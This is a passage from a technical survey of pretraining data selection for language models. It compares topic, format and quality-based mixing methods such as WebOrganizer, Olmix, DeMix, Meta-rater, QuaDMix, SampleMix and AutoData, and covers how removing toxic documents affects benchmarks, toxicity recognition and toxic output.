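| Product Page | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

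These changes suit the questions. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, while many HellaSwag passages describe everyday activities, so pages on cooking, sport and home repairs are good preparation for it. How useful a page is depends on the benchmark. The search for MMLU multiplied the share of Science & Technology by more than six, while the search for HellaSwag cut it almost in half.

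Some changes were common to both searches, such as reducing product pages and news articles, so some kinds of text may be overrepresented on the web for most purposes.

Wettig and colleagues also combined topics with formats. Searching over all 576 pairs would have taken a lot of compute and given noisy results, so they multiplied each topic's share by each format's share. With Science & Technology at 25.5% and Academic Writing at 16.9%, academic writing about science should make up 4.3% of the training text, or about 1.3 billion tokens. If topics and formats were unrelated, the pool would hold only about 0.2 billion tokens of it. The real figure must be higher, since much academic writing is about science. When the pool had too little text for a pair, they used every available page and took more from the other pairs to compensate.

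### What the larger models gained

The final models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 29 billion tokens. Wettig and colleagues tested each model on nine benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the two targets of the search. The other seven were the easy and hard parts of ARC, OpenBookQA, PIQA, Winogrande, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. The column for these seven shows their average score. They also report CORE, the 22-task score from *DataComp-LM*.

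| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | Other seven | All nine | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the pool | 30.3 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 26.1 |
| Clusters rebalanced | 31.8 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 26.9 |
| Topics rebalanced | 31.4 | 56.2 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 28.5 |
| Formats rebalanced | 31.7 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 53.4 | 27.1 |
| Topics and formats rebalanced | 32.7 | 60.1 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 28.2 |
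| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 29.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter, topics and formats rebalanced | 34.2 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 29.8 |
| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 59.0 | 57.6 | 55.1 | 29.4 |
| DCLM filter, topics and formats rebalanced | 33.8 | 63.1 | 58.3 | 56.1 | 30.2 |

Every mixture in the table beat random pages on the nine-test average, and combining topics with formats raised the average by 3.0 points. That gain is nearly three times UniMax's best gain in NVIDIA's experiments, although the two studies used different models and tests. It is also far larger than the seed noise in Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, about 0.24 points.

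The ranking of topics, formats and clusters is much less certain, because their averages are within half a point of each other and the results come from one model per mixture. Clusters did nearly as well as the hand-designed categories, so a developer could get over half of the combined gain without any labels. Labels have two advantages over clusters. Topic and format describe different things, so the two searches can be combined, and a person can see what the search changed.

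### Did tuning on the tests inflate the average?

The search for the mixture targeted two of the nine benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, but including them didn't inflate the average gain. With topics and formats combined, those two gained 2.5 points on average, while the other seven gained 3.2. With topics alone, the other seven gained 2.8 points, while HellaSwag lost 1.3.

However, some of the other tests resemble the targets. OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC consist of science questions, like much of MMLU, and the mixture contains six times the natural share of science pages. These three tests account for 17.3 of the 22.5 points gained across the seven. The remaining four gained only 1.3 points on average, and Social IQa lost 0.6. The improvement is real but concentrated in the subjects to which the search gave extra weight, as in NVIDIA's topic experiment.

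CORE is a broader check, though it includes HellaSwag. Rebalancing topics and formats together raised the CORE score from 26.1 to 28.2. This mixture slightly beat the FineWeb-Edu filter on the nine-test average (54.6 against 54.2), but the filter scored 0.9 higher on CORE. The choice of tests therefore affects the comparison with filters more than the one with random pages. Wettig and colleagues note that some CORE tasks are too hard for models of this size, so part of the score reflects guessing.

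The risk is clearer in the mixtures tuned for a single benchmark, which lowered scores on other tests. The topic and format mixture for MMLU raised that score to 33.2 but lowered HellaSwag from 57.5 to 54.1. Tuning topics alone for HellaSwag raised its score to 60.1, but the nine-test average fell to 51.2 and CORE fell to 24.0, both worse than with random pages. The final mixture seems to have avoided these losses because it targeted two dissimilar benchmarks. A developer who cares about many abilities would presumably want to target more than two.

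### Adding a mixture to a quality filter

To combine a quality filter with a mixture, Wettig and colleagues first used the mixture to set how many tokens each pair of topic and format should supply. They then filled each quota with the pair's highest-scoring pages. The minimum score therefore differed between pairs, so a science tutorial could be included with a lower score than a celebrity profile.

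This raised the average from 54.2 to 56.2 for the FineWeb-Edu filter and from 55.1 to 56.1 for the DCLM filter. Here the targeted tests do inflate the gains somewhat, since the gains on the other seven tests were 1.6 and 0.7 points. The 0.7-point gain is only about twice the rough estimate of noise for a difference between two runs.

Much of the difference comes from HellaSwag. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's rater had lowered the score from 57.5 to 56.0, probably because pages about everyday activities don't rate highly as teaching material for schools. Restoring those pages through the mixture raised the score to 62.5. Wettig and colleagues argue that it would be hard to get the same result by rewording the rater's instructions or choosing a different reference set, since neither gives precise control over the share of each topic and format.

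With the same mixture, the two filters also gave almost equal scores, 56.2 and 56.1. Much of the difference between them may have come from the topics and formats they tend to select.

### Filters as hidden mixtures

Any filter that prefers some kinds of page also changes the mix of topics and formats. FineWeb-Edu's rater raised Science & Technology from 4.1% to 15.8% of the data and encyclopedia-style "knowledge articles" from 3.6% to 15.2%, while entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6%. The DCLM classifier changed the topics less, doubling Science & Technology to 8.4% and leaving entertainment slightly above its original share.

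Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from these changes. They calculated the topic and format shares of the filtered text, then built a new training set with the same shares from randomly chosen pages. For example, a random science tutorial could replace a highly rated one. The percentages in the table show how much of the filter's gain over random pages the new set reproduced.

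| Filter | Average with the filter | Topic shares only | Format shares only | Topic and format shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 52.4 (29%) | 52.5 (33%) | 53.8 (84%) |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 51.8 (9%) | 52.0 (16%) | 52.8 (35%) |

For FineWeb-Edu, the mix of topics and formats mattered far more than which pages the rater chose within each topic and format. On MMLU alone, the mix recovered 73% of the gain. For DCLM, most of the benefit came from choosing particular pages within each topic and format.

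The percentages are less exact than they look because they are ratios of small differences. If each average has a standard deviation of 0.24 points, the standard deviation is about 12 percentage points for the 84% figure and about 9 for the 35% figure. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain a gap this wide between the two filters.

FineWeb-Edu's rater seems to detect useful pages within a topic and format, not just the topics and formats themselves, though the 84% figure alone doesn't show this. Under the mixture tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag, random pages gave an average of 54.6, and the pages that the rater scored highest gave 56.2. Choosing pages by score within each bucket therefore added 1.6 points with that mixture, but only 0.4 points with the filter's own. Some of the difference between these two gains may be noise.

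Copying FineWeb-Edu's shares recovered most of the filter's benchmark gain and hurt the model's predictions of general web pages much less than the filter did. On held-out pages from the pool, perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on random pages, 12.9 for the model trained on the copied mixture, and 14.7 for the model trained on filtered pages.

Wettig and colleagues caution that their predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and might not suit larger models. Both problems have shaped later work.

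### Olmix

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested each design choice in a RegMix-style search while preparing the training data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Many of their experiments used the 24 WebOrganizer topics.

Chen and colleagues first examined how small a trial model can be and still rank mixtures reliably. Rankings from models with 1 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.73 with rankings from models with 1 billion, while models with at least 15 million had correlations of about 0.89 or more. Chen and colleagues also inspected the public RegMix code and found that its "1M" model was closer to 15 million parameters, which may explain why Liu and colleagues succeeded with it. They chose 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens for their own trial models.

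The number of trial runs needed grew in proportion to the number of buckets. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m buckets, which is 75 for 24 topics, about a seventh as many as Wettig and colleagues used. This works with a simpler regression than decision trees. For each task i, the predicted loss is

loss_i = c_i + exp(A_i1 × p_1 + … + A_im × p_m)

Here p_j is the share of bucket j, c_i is a floor on the loss for task i, and the A values are fitted to the trial runs. If A_ij is negative, more text from bucket j lowers the loss on task i, but the effect shrinks as the loss approaches the floor.

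Wettig and colleagues found that decision trees predicted the order of topic mixtures more accurately than a formula of this kind, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.73 when targeting both benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse. The number of trial runs probably explains at least part of the disagreement, since decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well in Chen and colleagues' tests, and Wettig and colleagues had 512.

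Olmix also builds a repetition limit into the search, much like UniMax's cap on epochs. With a limit of four epochs, a bucket of 10 billion tokens can make up at most 4% of a run of 1 trillion tokens, but only about 0.7% of a run of 6 trillion. As Chen and colleagues loosened the limit, the search put more weight on software development pages and less on literature, which suggests that literature had been a substitute for more useful text that was in short supply.

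The mixture with the lowest predicted loss wasn't the best one for the larger model. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding a penalty for moving away from the natural shares, like the one in Wettig and colleagues' search. Because the regression makes errors, a search with no penalty tends to pick mixtures whose predicted loss is too low.

Developers also keep adding and revising datasets, and repeating the whole search each time takes a lot of compute. Olmix can freeze the ratios among the buckets that haven't changed and treat them as a single bucket. If three topics have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the search gives a new code dataset 60% of the mixture, the topics split the remaining 40% into 10%, 10% and 20%.

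Chen and colleagues tested this over five updates, which expanded the 24 web topics to 64 buckets, including code, mathematics, scientific papers and other sources. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and compared each mixture with one that kept every bucket's natural share.

| Method | Trial runs over five updates | Improvement over natural shares |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the full search | 832 | 12.2% |
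| Freeze all unchanged buckets | 216 | 11.6% |
| Freeze most of them | 272 | 12.0% |

The best mixture from the last method matched the final performance of natural shares in about a third of the training steps. But these percentages aren't comparable with the three-point gain from WebOrganizer, because they measure relative improvement in bits per byte on correct answers, not accuracy, and because the search optimised the same kind of score. The tasks also include mathematics and programming, so part of the gain probably came from adding more code and mathematics rather than from a better balance of web topics.

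### DeMix

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, avoid training a separate model for every mixture. Their method, DeMix, starts with a base model trained on general text and makes one copy for each of seven datasets. Each copy then trains on a half-and-half blend of its own dataset and general text. To imitate a mixture, DeMix averages the parameters of the copies, weighted by the datasets' shares:

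θ_mix = α_1 × θ_1 + … + α_7 × θ_7

Here θ_i is the parameters of copy i, and α_i is the share of dataset i. The averaged model only approximates a model trained on the mixture, and the approximation relies on the copies staying fairly close to the base model. After the seven training runs, testing each new mixture takes only as much compute as running the benchmarks.

To check the approximation, Li and colleagues trained 96 models on random mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. The averaged models ranked these mixtures with an average correlation of 0.81 and required about 211 billion training tokens. Ordinary trial models reached a correlation of 0.53 with a similar number of tokens and needed 1,344 billion to reach 0.82.

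But the accuracy depended heavily on the type of test. The correlation was 0.98 for mathematics and 0.64 for general benchmarks such as HellaSwag and PIQA. Among the best quarter of mixtures, the correlation for general benchmarks was zero, so the averaged models were no help in picking the best of those mixtures for general ability.

The models in the final comparison have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows each search method's best result. The average rank is where each model would place among the 96 reference models across general, code and mathematics tests, so lower is better. CLIMB is a method similar to RegMix that searches in several rounds.

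| Mixture | Search cost in tokens | General | Code | Mathematics | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None | 59.0 | 18.3 | 9.6 | 36.7 |
| RegMix | 448 billion | 59.2 | 20.1 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| CLIMB | 448 billion | 58.7 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 |
| DeMix | 212 billion | 58.8 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 24.0 |

DeMix got the best rank with less than half the search compute, but its lead is uncertain. Its rank varied from 24.0 to 29.3 depending on how many averaged models the search used. That range is wider than the gap between the three methods. When Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures, DeMix's best rank was 27.7 and CLIMB's was 30.0.

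All three searches raised the code and mathematics scores, while the general scores stayed within about a quarter of a point of those for equal shares. The seven datasets included specialised code and mathematics collections, and adding more of those predictably raises scores on code and mathematics tests. The results are good evidence that a search can balance such different sources, but they provide little evidence on whether rebalancing the topics of ordinary web pages would improve general ability.

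## Do several attributes together beat a single score?

Adding Wettig and colleagues' topic and format quotas to a quality filter improved results by one or two points, which suggests that different labels carry different information. Several groups have since tried to use more of this information, either by merging many quality scores or by choosing the levels of quality, topic and repetition jointly. Their combinations usually beat the best single score, but by much less than that score beats random selection. The method of combining also matters, since a plain average of several scores can do worse than any one of them.

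### What one score misses

Different scores help with different tests. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 ways of selecting text by a single criterion, using models with 1.3 billion parameters. The best method selected pages by educational value, using a rater from the earlier QuRating project. It gained 4.9 points over random selection on general-knowledge tests but lost 1.9 on reading comprehension. Selecting pages that share the vocabulary of books gained 3.0 points on commonsense reasoning but lowered scores on general knowledge and reading comprehension.

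A single score also depends a good deal on chance. In one test on Arabic text, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the random seed used to pick a quality classifier's training examples affected the final language model's results more than changing the language model's own seed. Combining several raters could cancel out some of this randomness, as averaging does for most noisy measurements.

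The pages that score highest on any one measure also tend to be less varied. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, mapped FineWeb pages by content and found that high-scoring pages cluster more tightly than FineWeb as a whole. Models trained on those pages improved quickly at first, then slowed. Selecting for variety alone was worse, because it discarded so many good pages that the models did worse than those trained on unselected FineWeb.

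Variety is harder to score than quality because a page is redundant only if the set already contains others like it. Fan and colleagues' method, DataMask, therefore scores whole sets of pages. It gives every page a selection probability, draws several sets, rates each one for quality and variety together, and raises the probabilities of pages in the better sets. Training on the final selection, about a tenth of FineWeb, improved the average benchmark score by 2.6% over training on FineWeb itself, but by only 0.7% over the best competing selection.

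### Three designs

Meta-rater learns a weight for each of many quality scores. *QuaDMix* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer scores but gives each topic its own rule for how many copies of a document to include based on its quality. *SampleMix* (Xi, Kong and colleagues, 2025) weights every document by its quality and by how unusual its content is.

| Method | Model size | Training tokens | Random or natural mix | Best single score | Combination | Gain over best single score |
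|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rater | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 43.78 | 46.16 | 47.01 | +0.85 |
| QuaDMix | 530 million | 500 billion | 32.3 | 37.4 | 39.0 | +1.6 |
| SampleMix | 1 billion | 100 billion | 46.13 | 47.58 | 47.77 | +0.19 |

The scores are average accuracies on eight or nine benchmarks, which differ between studies, so scores are comparable only within a row. Judging by the variation between seeds in Yamaguchi and colleagues' runs, a difference of a third of a point between two runs could easily be chance. SampleMix's gain over its best single signal is well within that range, but the other two gains are probably real.

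### Meta-rater

Zhuang and colleagues gave 25 scores to each document in SlimPajama, a cleaned public corpus of 627 billion tokens. Eleven are simple measurements such as the number of sentences. Three compare the document's wording with books, Wikipedia and mathematical text, as DSIR does. The other 11 come from trained rater models, including FineWeb-Edu's and four new ones for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The team trained the new ones on 500,000 documents graded by Llama-3.3-70B.

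A document's overall score is a weighted sum,

Q(x) = w_1 × Q_1(x) + … + w_25 × Q_25(x)

and the model trains on the documents with the highest sums. To find the weights, Zhuang and colleagues adapted RegMix, drawing a few hundred random sets of weights instead of random mixtures. They then averaged the sets with the lowest predicted validation loss. They also fixed the share of each source, so the scores only decided which documents to take from within a source.

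Learning the weights turned out to be essential. The next table compares it with giving every score the same weight.

| Scores combined | Best one tested alone | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new raters | 45.89 | 44.13 | 46.35 |
| All 11 trained raters | 46.16 | 45.49 | 46.60 |
| All 25 scores | 46.16 | 44.65 | 47.01 |

Combining the four new raters with equal weights did worse than using any one of them alone. Zhuang and colleagues point out that the scores have very different distributions, so an equal sum doesn't give them equal influence. Keeping only documents that passed all four raters' thresholds scored 45.17, also slightly below the worst of the four used alone.

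Scoring the corpus used 1.4 times as much compute as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the four new raters used about three quarters of the scoring compute. The search for weights added less than 1%. Zhuang and colleagues have released the labels, so other developers can reuse them, but a developer starting from scratch might reasonably use fewer raters. FineWeb-Edu's rater alone gained 2.0 of the 3.2 points with about one seventy-fifth of the total scoring compute.

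Meta-rater's gains over random selection persisted in larger models. The gain was 1.7 points for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. For a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens, Zhuang and colleagues report a gain of 3.12 points, but two of their averages seem to be swapped. The scores for the three groups of tests imply an average of 52.88 for random selection, not 52.12, which reduces the gain to 2.36. At both sizes they compared Meta-rater only with random selection, so nobody knows whether its advantage over a single good score also persists.

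### QuaDMix

Liu and colleagues scored the pages of RefinedWeb with Ask-LLM, FineWeb-Edu's rater and the DCLM classifier, and sorted them into 26 topics. Within each topic, QuaDMix merges the three scores, using weights specific to that topic, and ranks the pages. Write r for a page's rank, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. The expected number of copies of the page is

S(r) = (2 / (1 + e^(−λ(ω − r))))^η + ε if r ≤ ω, and ε otherwise

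The cutoff is ω, and λ controls how steeply the number of copies falls as r approaches it. The exponent η scales the number of copies, and ε gives pages past the cutoff a small chance of being included. Suppose a topic has ω = 0.05, λ = 100, η = 1 and ε = 0.001. A page at the 1% mark gets about 1.96 copies, which means one copy and a 96% chance of a second. A page at the 4% mark gets about 1.46 copies, and a page at the 5% mark gets about one. A page at the 6% mark has a one in a thousand chance of being included.

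Each topic has seven parameters, three for the weights and four for the curve, for a total of 182. To set them, Liu and colleagues ran a RegMix-style search with 3,000 models of 1 million parameters. Each small model took about one GPU-hour, so the search used about 3,000 GPU-hours, more than the roughly 2,300 used to train the final 530-million-parameter model on 32 GPUs for three days. Chen and colleagues later found that models this small rank mixtures much less reliably than slightly larger ones, so the search may have missed better settings.

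The search also covered only strict filters, because Liu and colleagues capped ω at 0.1. The final selection had 30 billion tokens, and the model trained on it about 17 times over. Loosening the cutoff to admit 90 billion tokens lowered the average from 39.0 to 36.8, and admitting 180 billion lowered it to 35.1. In this experiment, repeating the highest-scoring pages many times worked better than adding new pages with lower scores.

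Most of the benefit came from merging two raters. Combining FineWeb-Edu's rater with the DCLM classifier gave a score of 38.7, compared with 37.4 for the better of the two alone. Adding Ask-LLM raised the score only to 39.0. The topic-specific curves seem to have contributed less. The full search beat keeping the highest-scoring pages by 0.6 points when the DCLM classifier was the only rater, but did 0.3 points worse when Ask-LLM was the only rater.

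SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, accounts for almost a third of QuaDMix's gain in average score over FineWeb-Edu's rater. SVAMP scores ranged from 2.3 to 12.2 across the experiments.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, pooling the pages that each of the three filters selected and removing duplicates. This scored 36.0, worse than FineWeb-Edu's rater or the DCLM classifier alone. The pooled set had 74 billion tokens, so looser selection may explain part of the drop.

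The parameters depend on the text that the small models try to predict. The main version used OpenHermes 2.5, which also supplied good examples for the DCLM classifier. A second version, which scored 39.5, used training questions from five of the nine benchmarks in the final evaluation. Liu and colleagues highlight this second version's 7.2-point gain over random selection.

### SampleMix

SampleMix doesn't set shares for sources or topics at all. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o grade about 420,000 SlimPajama documents on seven criteria and trained a small model to predict the total, from 0 to 10. To measure variety, they grouped the whole corpus into clusters of similar documents. A document gets a high variety score if its cluster is loosely packed and far from other clusters. With both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the document's weight is

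p(x) = 0.8 × d(x) + 0.2 × q(x)

where d is variety and q is quality. The number of copies is proportional to e^(p(x)/0.2), so a document whose weight is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as many copies. The copies must add up to the token budget, which means that the amount of repetition adjusts to the budget automatically. When Xi and colleagues shrank the pool from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion and kept the budget at 100 billion, SampleMix dropped about 18% of the documents and repeated others to fill the gap. It still beat the natural mix, by 0.8 points.

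Nearly all of the gain comes from variety. Weighting by variety alone scored 47.58, just below the combination's 47.77, while weighting by quality alone scored 45.53, which is worse than SlimPajama's natural mix. Xi and colleagues tried six balances between the two signals and kept the one that did best on the same benchmarks, which would tend to inflate the combination's score slightly.

The failure of weighting by quality alone is surprising, because Zhuang and colleagues gained 1.5 to 2.4 points from single trained raters on the same corpus. The results may differ because Zhuang and colleagues held each source's share fixed, whereas SampleMix lets the shares change. Its quality rater scores scientific papers and books highest, so weighting by quality alone probably reduced the share of tokens from the web. Xi and colleagues suggest another reason, that SlimPajama had already been filtered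 for quality.

SampleMix kept its lead over other mixtures at 8 billion parameters, scoring 54.86 against 53.17 for the natural mix and 53.58 for DoReMi. At both model sizes, the competing methods differed only in how much data they took from each source, and none selected documents by quality.

### Olmo 3's repetition curves

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used topic and quality together in a full-scale training run. They first deduplicated their web pages, reducing them from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, so that any later repetition would be deliberate. They then sorted the pages into WebOrganizer's 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality buckets, making 480 buckets. Their quality classifier resembles DCLM's, but its examples of good text also include chatbot conversations.

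The Olmix search sets how many tokens each topic should supply. Within the topic, a curve sets how many copies to take of a page at each quality rank. If x runs from 0 for the worst page in the topic to 1 for the best, the curve is

f(x) = C × (x − 0.4)^p × e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4, and 0 below that

The worst 40% of every topic is therefore left out. A computer search picks C, p and λ so that the average of f over the whole topic equals the tokens needed divided by the tokens available, and the average over the best 5% is at most seven copies. Ettinger and colleagues found this limit by experiment.

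Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture calls for 150 billion, an average of 1.5 copies. One curve that meets both conditions has p = 2, λ = 0 and C = 20.8.

| Quality rank within the topic | Tokens available | Average copies | Tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 40% | 40 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 60% | 20 billion | 0.28 | 5.6 billion |
| 60% to 80% | 20 billion | 1.94 | 38.9 billion |
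| 80% to 95% | 15 billion | 4.74 | 71.1 billion |
| Best 5% | 5 billion | 6.89 | 34.5 billion |

An ordinary filter that dropped the same 40% of pages would repeat all the others 2.5 times. The curve concentrates far more of the repetition on the best pages. It also limits the mixture to 4.2 times the available text on any topic, which is seven copies of 60% of the pages.

Ettinger and colleagues tested the two attributes separately and together, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are bits per byte on three groups of tasks, so lower is better.

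| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mixture only | 1.005 | 0.778 | 0.872 |
| Quality curve only | 1.022 | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| Average of the two methods' token counts | 1.004 | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| A quality curve for each topic | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.783 |

This comparison is the most direct evidence that topic and quality work better together, because it tests each attribute alone and both together on the same pool. The joint method was best on all three groups, although its lead over the topic mixture on question answering was only about 1%. Averaging the two sets of token counts lost much of the benefit.

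A second experiment compared quality curves with filters that keep the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages and repeat them equally. The curves did better on every group of tasks. On question answering they scored 1.000, against 1.031 for the best filter (lower is better). However, the run in the table above that used only a quality curve scored 1.022, and Ettinger and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 1.022 is the right figure to compare, most of the advantage on question answering disappears, though the curves would still be clearly ahead on code.

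### AutoData

All of these methods fix the form of the rule and search for its numerical values. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead used language-model agents to write the rule itself as a short program. The agents could use each document's length, the variety of its word sequences (n-grams), its perplexity under a small language model, and its WebOrganizer topic and format.

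Each program had to choose 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token NVIDIA corpus that had already been clustered, scored and rebalanced. The system trained four 125-million-parameter models, identical except for their seeds, on a sample of the chosen documents. It returned the results to the agent, which then wrote a new version of the program. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,200 programs in total. The goal was a lower validation loss in half of the searches and a higher CORE benchmark score in the other half.

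Meng and colleagues then used the best program for each target to train larger models. The table gives averages over three seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models. A perfect CORE score is 1, and the spread is the standard deviation of CORE.

| Selection from ClimbMix | CORE | Spread | Validation loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.261 | 0.006 | 0.706 |
| DCLM classifier | 0.247 | 0.002 | 0.750 |
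| Middling perplexity | 0.254 | 0.005 | 0.727 |
| RegMix on topics | 0.257 | 0.008 | 0.712 |
| Best program for validation loss | 0.265 | 0.009 | 0.707 |
| Best program for CORE | 0.273 | 0.013 | 0.706 |

The best program beat random selection by 0.012, which is less than its spread across seeds. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the gains on CORE are statistically significant. The program also did slightly worse than random selection at one of the five model sizes they tested.

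The evidence that a second round of strict filtering does harm is stronger. Selection with the DCLM classifier scored 0.014 below random selection, with little variation between seeds, and was also behind at the three next-largest sizes. Its high validation loss is less informative because the held-out text is a random piece of ClimbMix. Random selection matches that text by design, so any method that changes the mix of documents is at a disadvantage.

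Despite the failure, the first round seems to have helped. NanoChat, an open project for training small models quickly, cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 27% when it switched from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix. After that first round, the remaining pages with low DCLM scores are presumably much better than typical web pages, so removing them reduces variety and brings little benefit.

The agents' best programs avoid this by favoring high-scoring documents only slightly. The program for CORE takes half its documents at random. For the other half, it draws twice as many candidates as it needs and scores them on length, n-gram variety, perplexity and the ratio of characters to tokens. It adds a bonus for documents stored near other high-scoring ones, then random noise, and keeps the higher-scoring half. A document that always ranked in the top half would be only 1.5 times as likely to enter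 the training set as under random selection, and one that never did would be half as likely. A filter that keeps the top 2.6% makes those documents about 38 times as likely to enter and excludes the rest.

The best program for validation loss takes a third of its documents at random. It sorts the remaining candidates into groups of three and keeps one from each group after adding noise to the scores. Gemini's best program selects 85% at random. Claude's best program keeps each combination of topic, format and length at its natural proportion and chooses mostly at random within each combination, with penalties for very short or repetitive pages. It has no separate share of randomly selected documents.

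Topic and format labels don't seem to have been necessary. GPT-5.5 and Claude used them in roughly nine programs out of ten and Gemini in almost none, yet the three agents' best programs improved validation loss by similar amounts. The best program for CORE uses neither label. In a separate search on part of the pool, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one kind of label at a time. Perplexity alone reached 0.95037 bits per byte and topic and format alone reached 0.95041. Using all eight available features together did no better, at 0.95048, while random selection gave 0.95181.

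### What developers disclose

Some developers report using many labels at once without showing how much the labels help. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for properties including educational value, subject and safety. They used the labels and experiments on small models to tune the training mixture at the level of individual documents, but didn't publish the experimental results.

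*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), from another Alibaba team, describes the procedure in more detail. The model has 300 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run on a phone, and was trained on about 4.1 trillion tokens. The developers labelled each document by domain, quality, knowledge density, difficulty and style, and made a bucket for each combination of labels. Quality, density and difficulty have three levels each, which makes 27 combinations before counting domain and style.

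The MNN team set different bucket shares for each of four training stages. They argue that the best share for a domain depends on which of its documents the model will see, so tuning one attribute at a time can give the wrong shares. They narrowed down the many possible mixtures by averaging the parameters of trial models, much as DeMix does, then chose among the best candidates by training on the actual mixtures.

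The description of MNN-Pocket's pretraining doesn't include a comparison between its joint buckets and a simpler mixture, such as one based on domain and a single quality score. The model does well against others of its size, but its developers also rewrote some of the training text and used four specialised models to teach the finished one, so we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much the joint buckets contributed.

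## What happens when toxic documents are removed or kept?

Many developers remove toxic text before pretraining because they expect the model to produce less of it. The evidence mostly supports them, but filtering can also change general benchmark scores and the model's ability to recognise toxic text, which matters for uses such as content moderation. These three outcomes don't always improve together. NVIDIA's results with toxicity buckets can't show this trade-off, because using the buckets probably added toxic text and the team reported only general benchmarks.

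### Five thresholds on C4

Longpre and colleagues measured all three outcomes. They scored the pages of C4 with Perspective API, which was trained on online comments that people had marked as obscene, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the service's documentation suggests filtering thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. They trained a model on the pages left after filtering at each of five thresholds. They also trained one without the least toxic pages and one without any page containing a word from a list of obscenities.

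They tested recognition by fine-tuning each model to detect offensive or hateful text and scoring it on four test sets. They tested output by having the models continue a range of prompts, some designed to draw out toxic or biased text, and using Perspective API to find the highly toxic continuations. The table gives the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

| Pages kept | Share of C4 | Question answering | Recognising toxicity | Toxic output |
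|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the least toxic | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Scores up to 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Scores up to 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Scores up to 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Scores up to 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Scores up to 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| No listed obscenities | 79% | Not reported | −1.8 | −25.6 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but each tightening also made the model slightly worse at answering questions and recognising toxicity. Recognition fell most on difficult cases. Under the strictest filter, the score on one set of examples written to fool classifiers fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

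Longpre and colleagues trained one model per setting, so the small differences are uncertain. They report the unfiltered C4 model's recognition scores twice, and the two sets differ by 1.9 points on one test but by only about 0.1 on the average of all four. The steady trend across five thresholds is more convincing than any single result. Filtering *The Pile* produced the same pattern, with smaller effects at the strictest threshold.

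Another weakness of the figures for toxic output is that Perspective API both filtered the training pages and scored the results. If it misses some kinds of hostility, they will stay in the corpus and go undetected in the output.

Unlike toxicity filters, quality filters raised toxic output, by 7% to 11% in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that the most toxic pages had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. In *The Pile*, books contained the most profanity and sexual content and also scored well for quality. But removing the highest-quality pages instead also raised toxic output by about 10%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

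### Toxic text or just less text?

Longpre and colleagues caution that the lower question-answering scores may come from having less training data. A smaller corpus doesn't always lower scores, since all four of their quality filters raised the question-answering average. But quality filters remove mostly poor text. Removing toxic pages discards a lot of usable prose, because the pages that Perspective API rated as highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as the average page and scored higher with the quality classifier.

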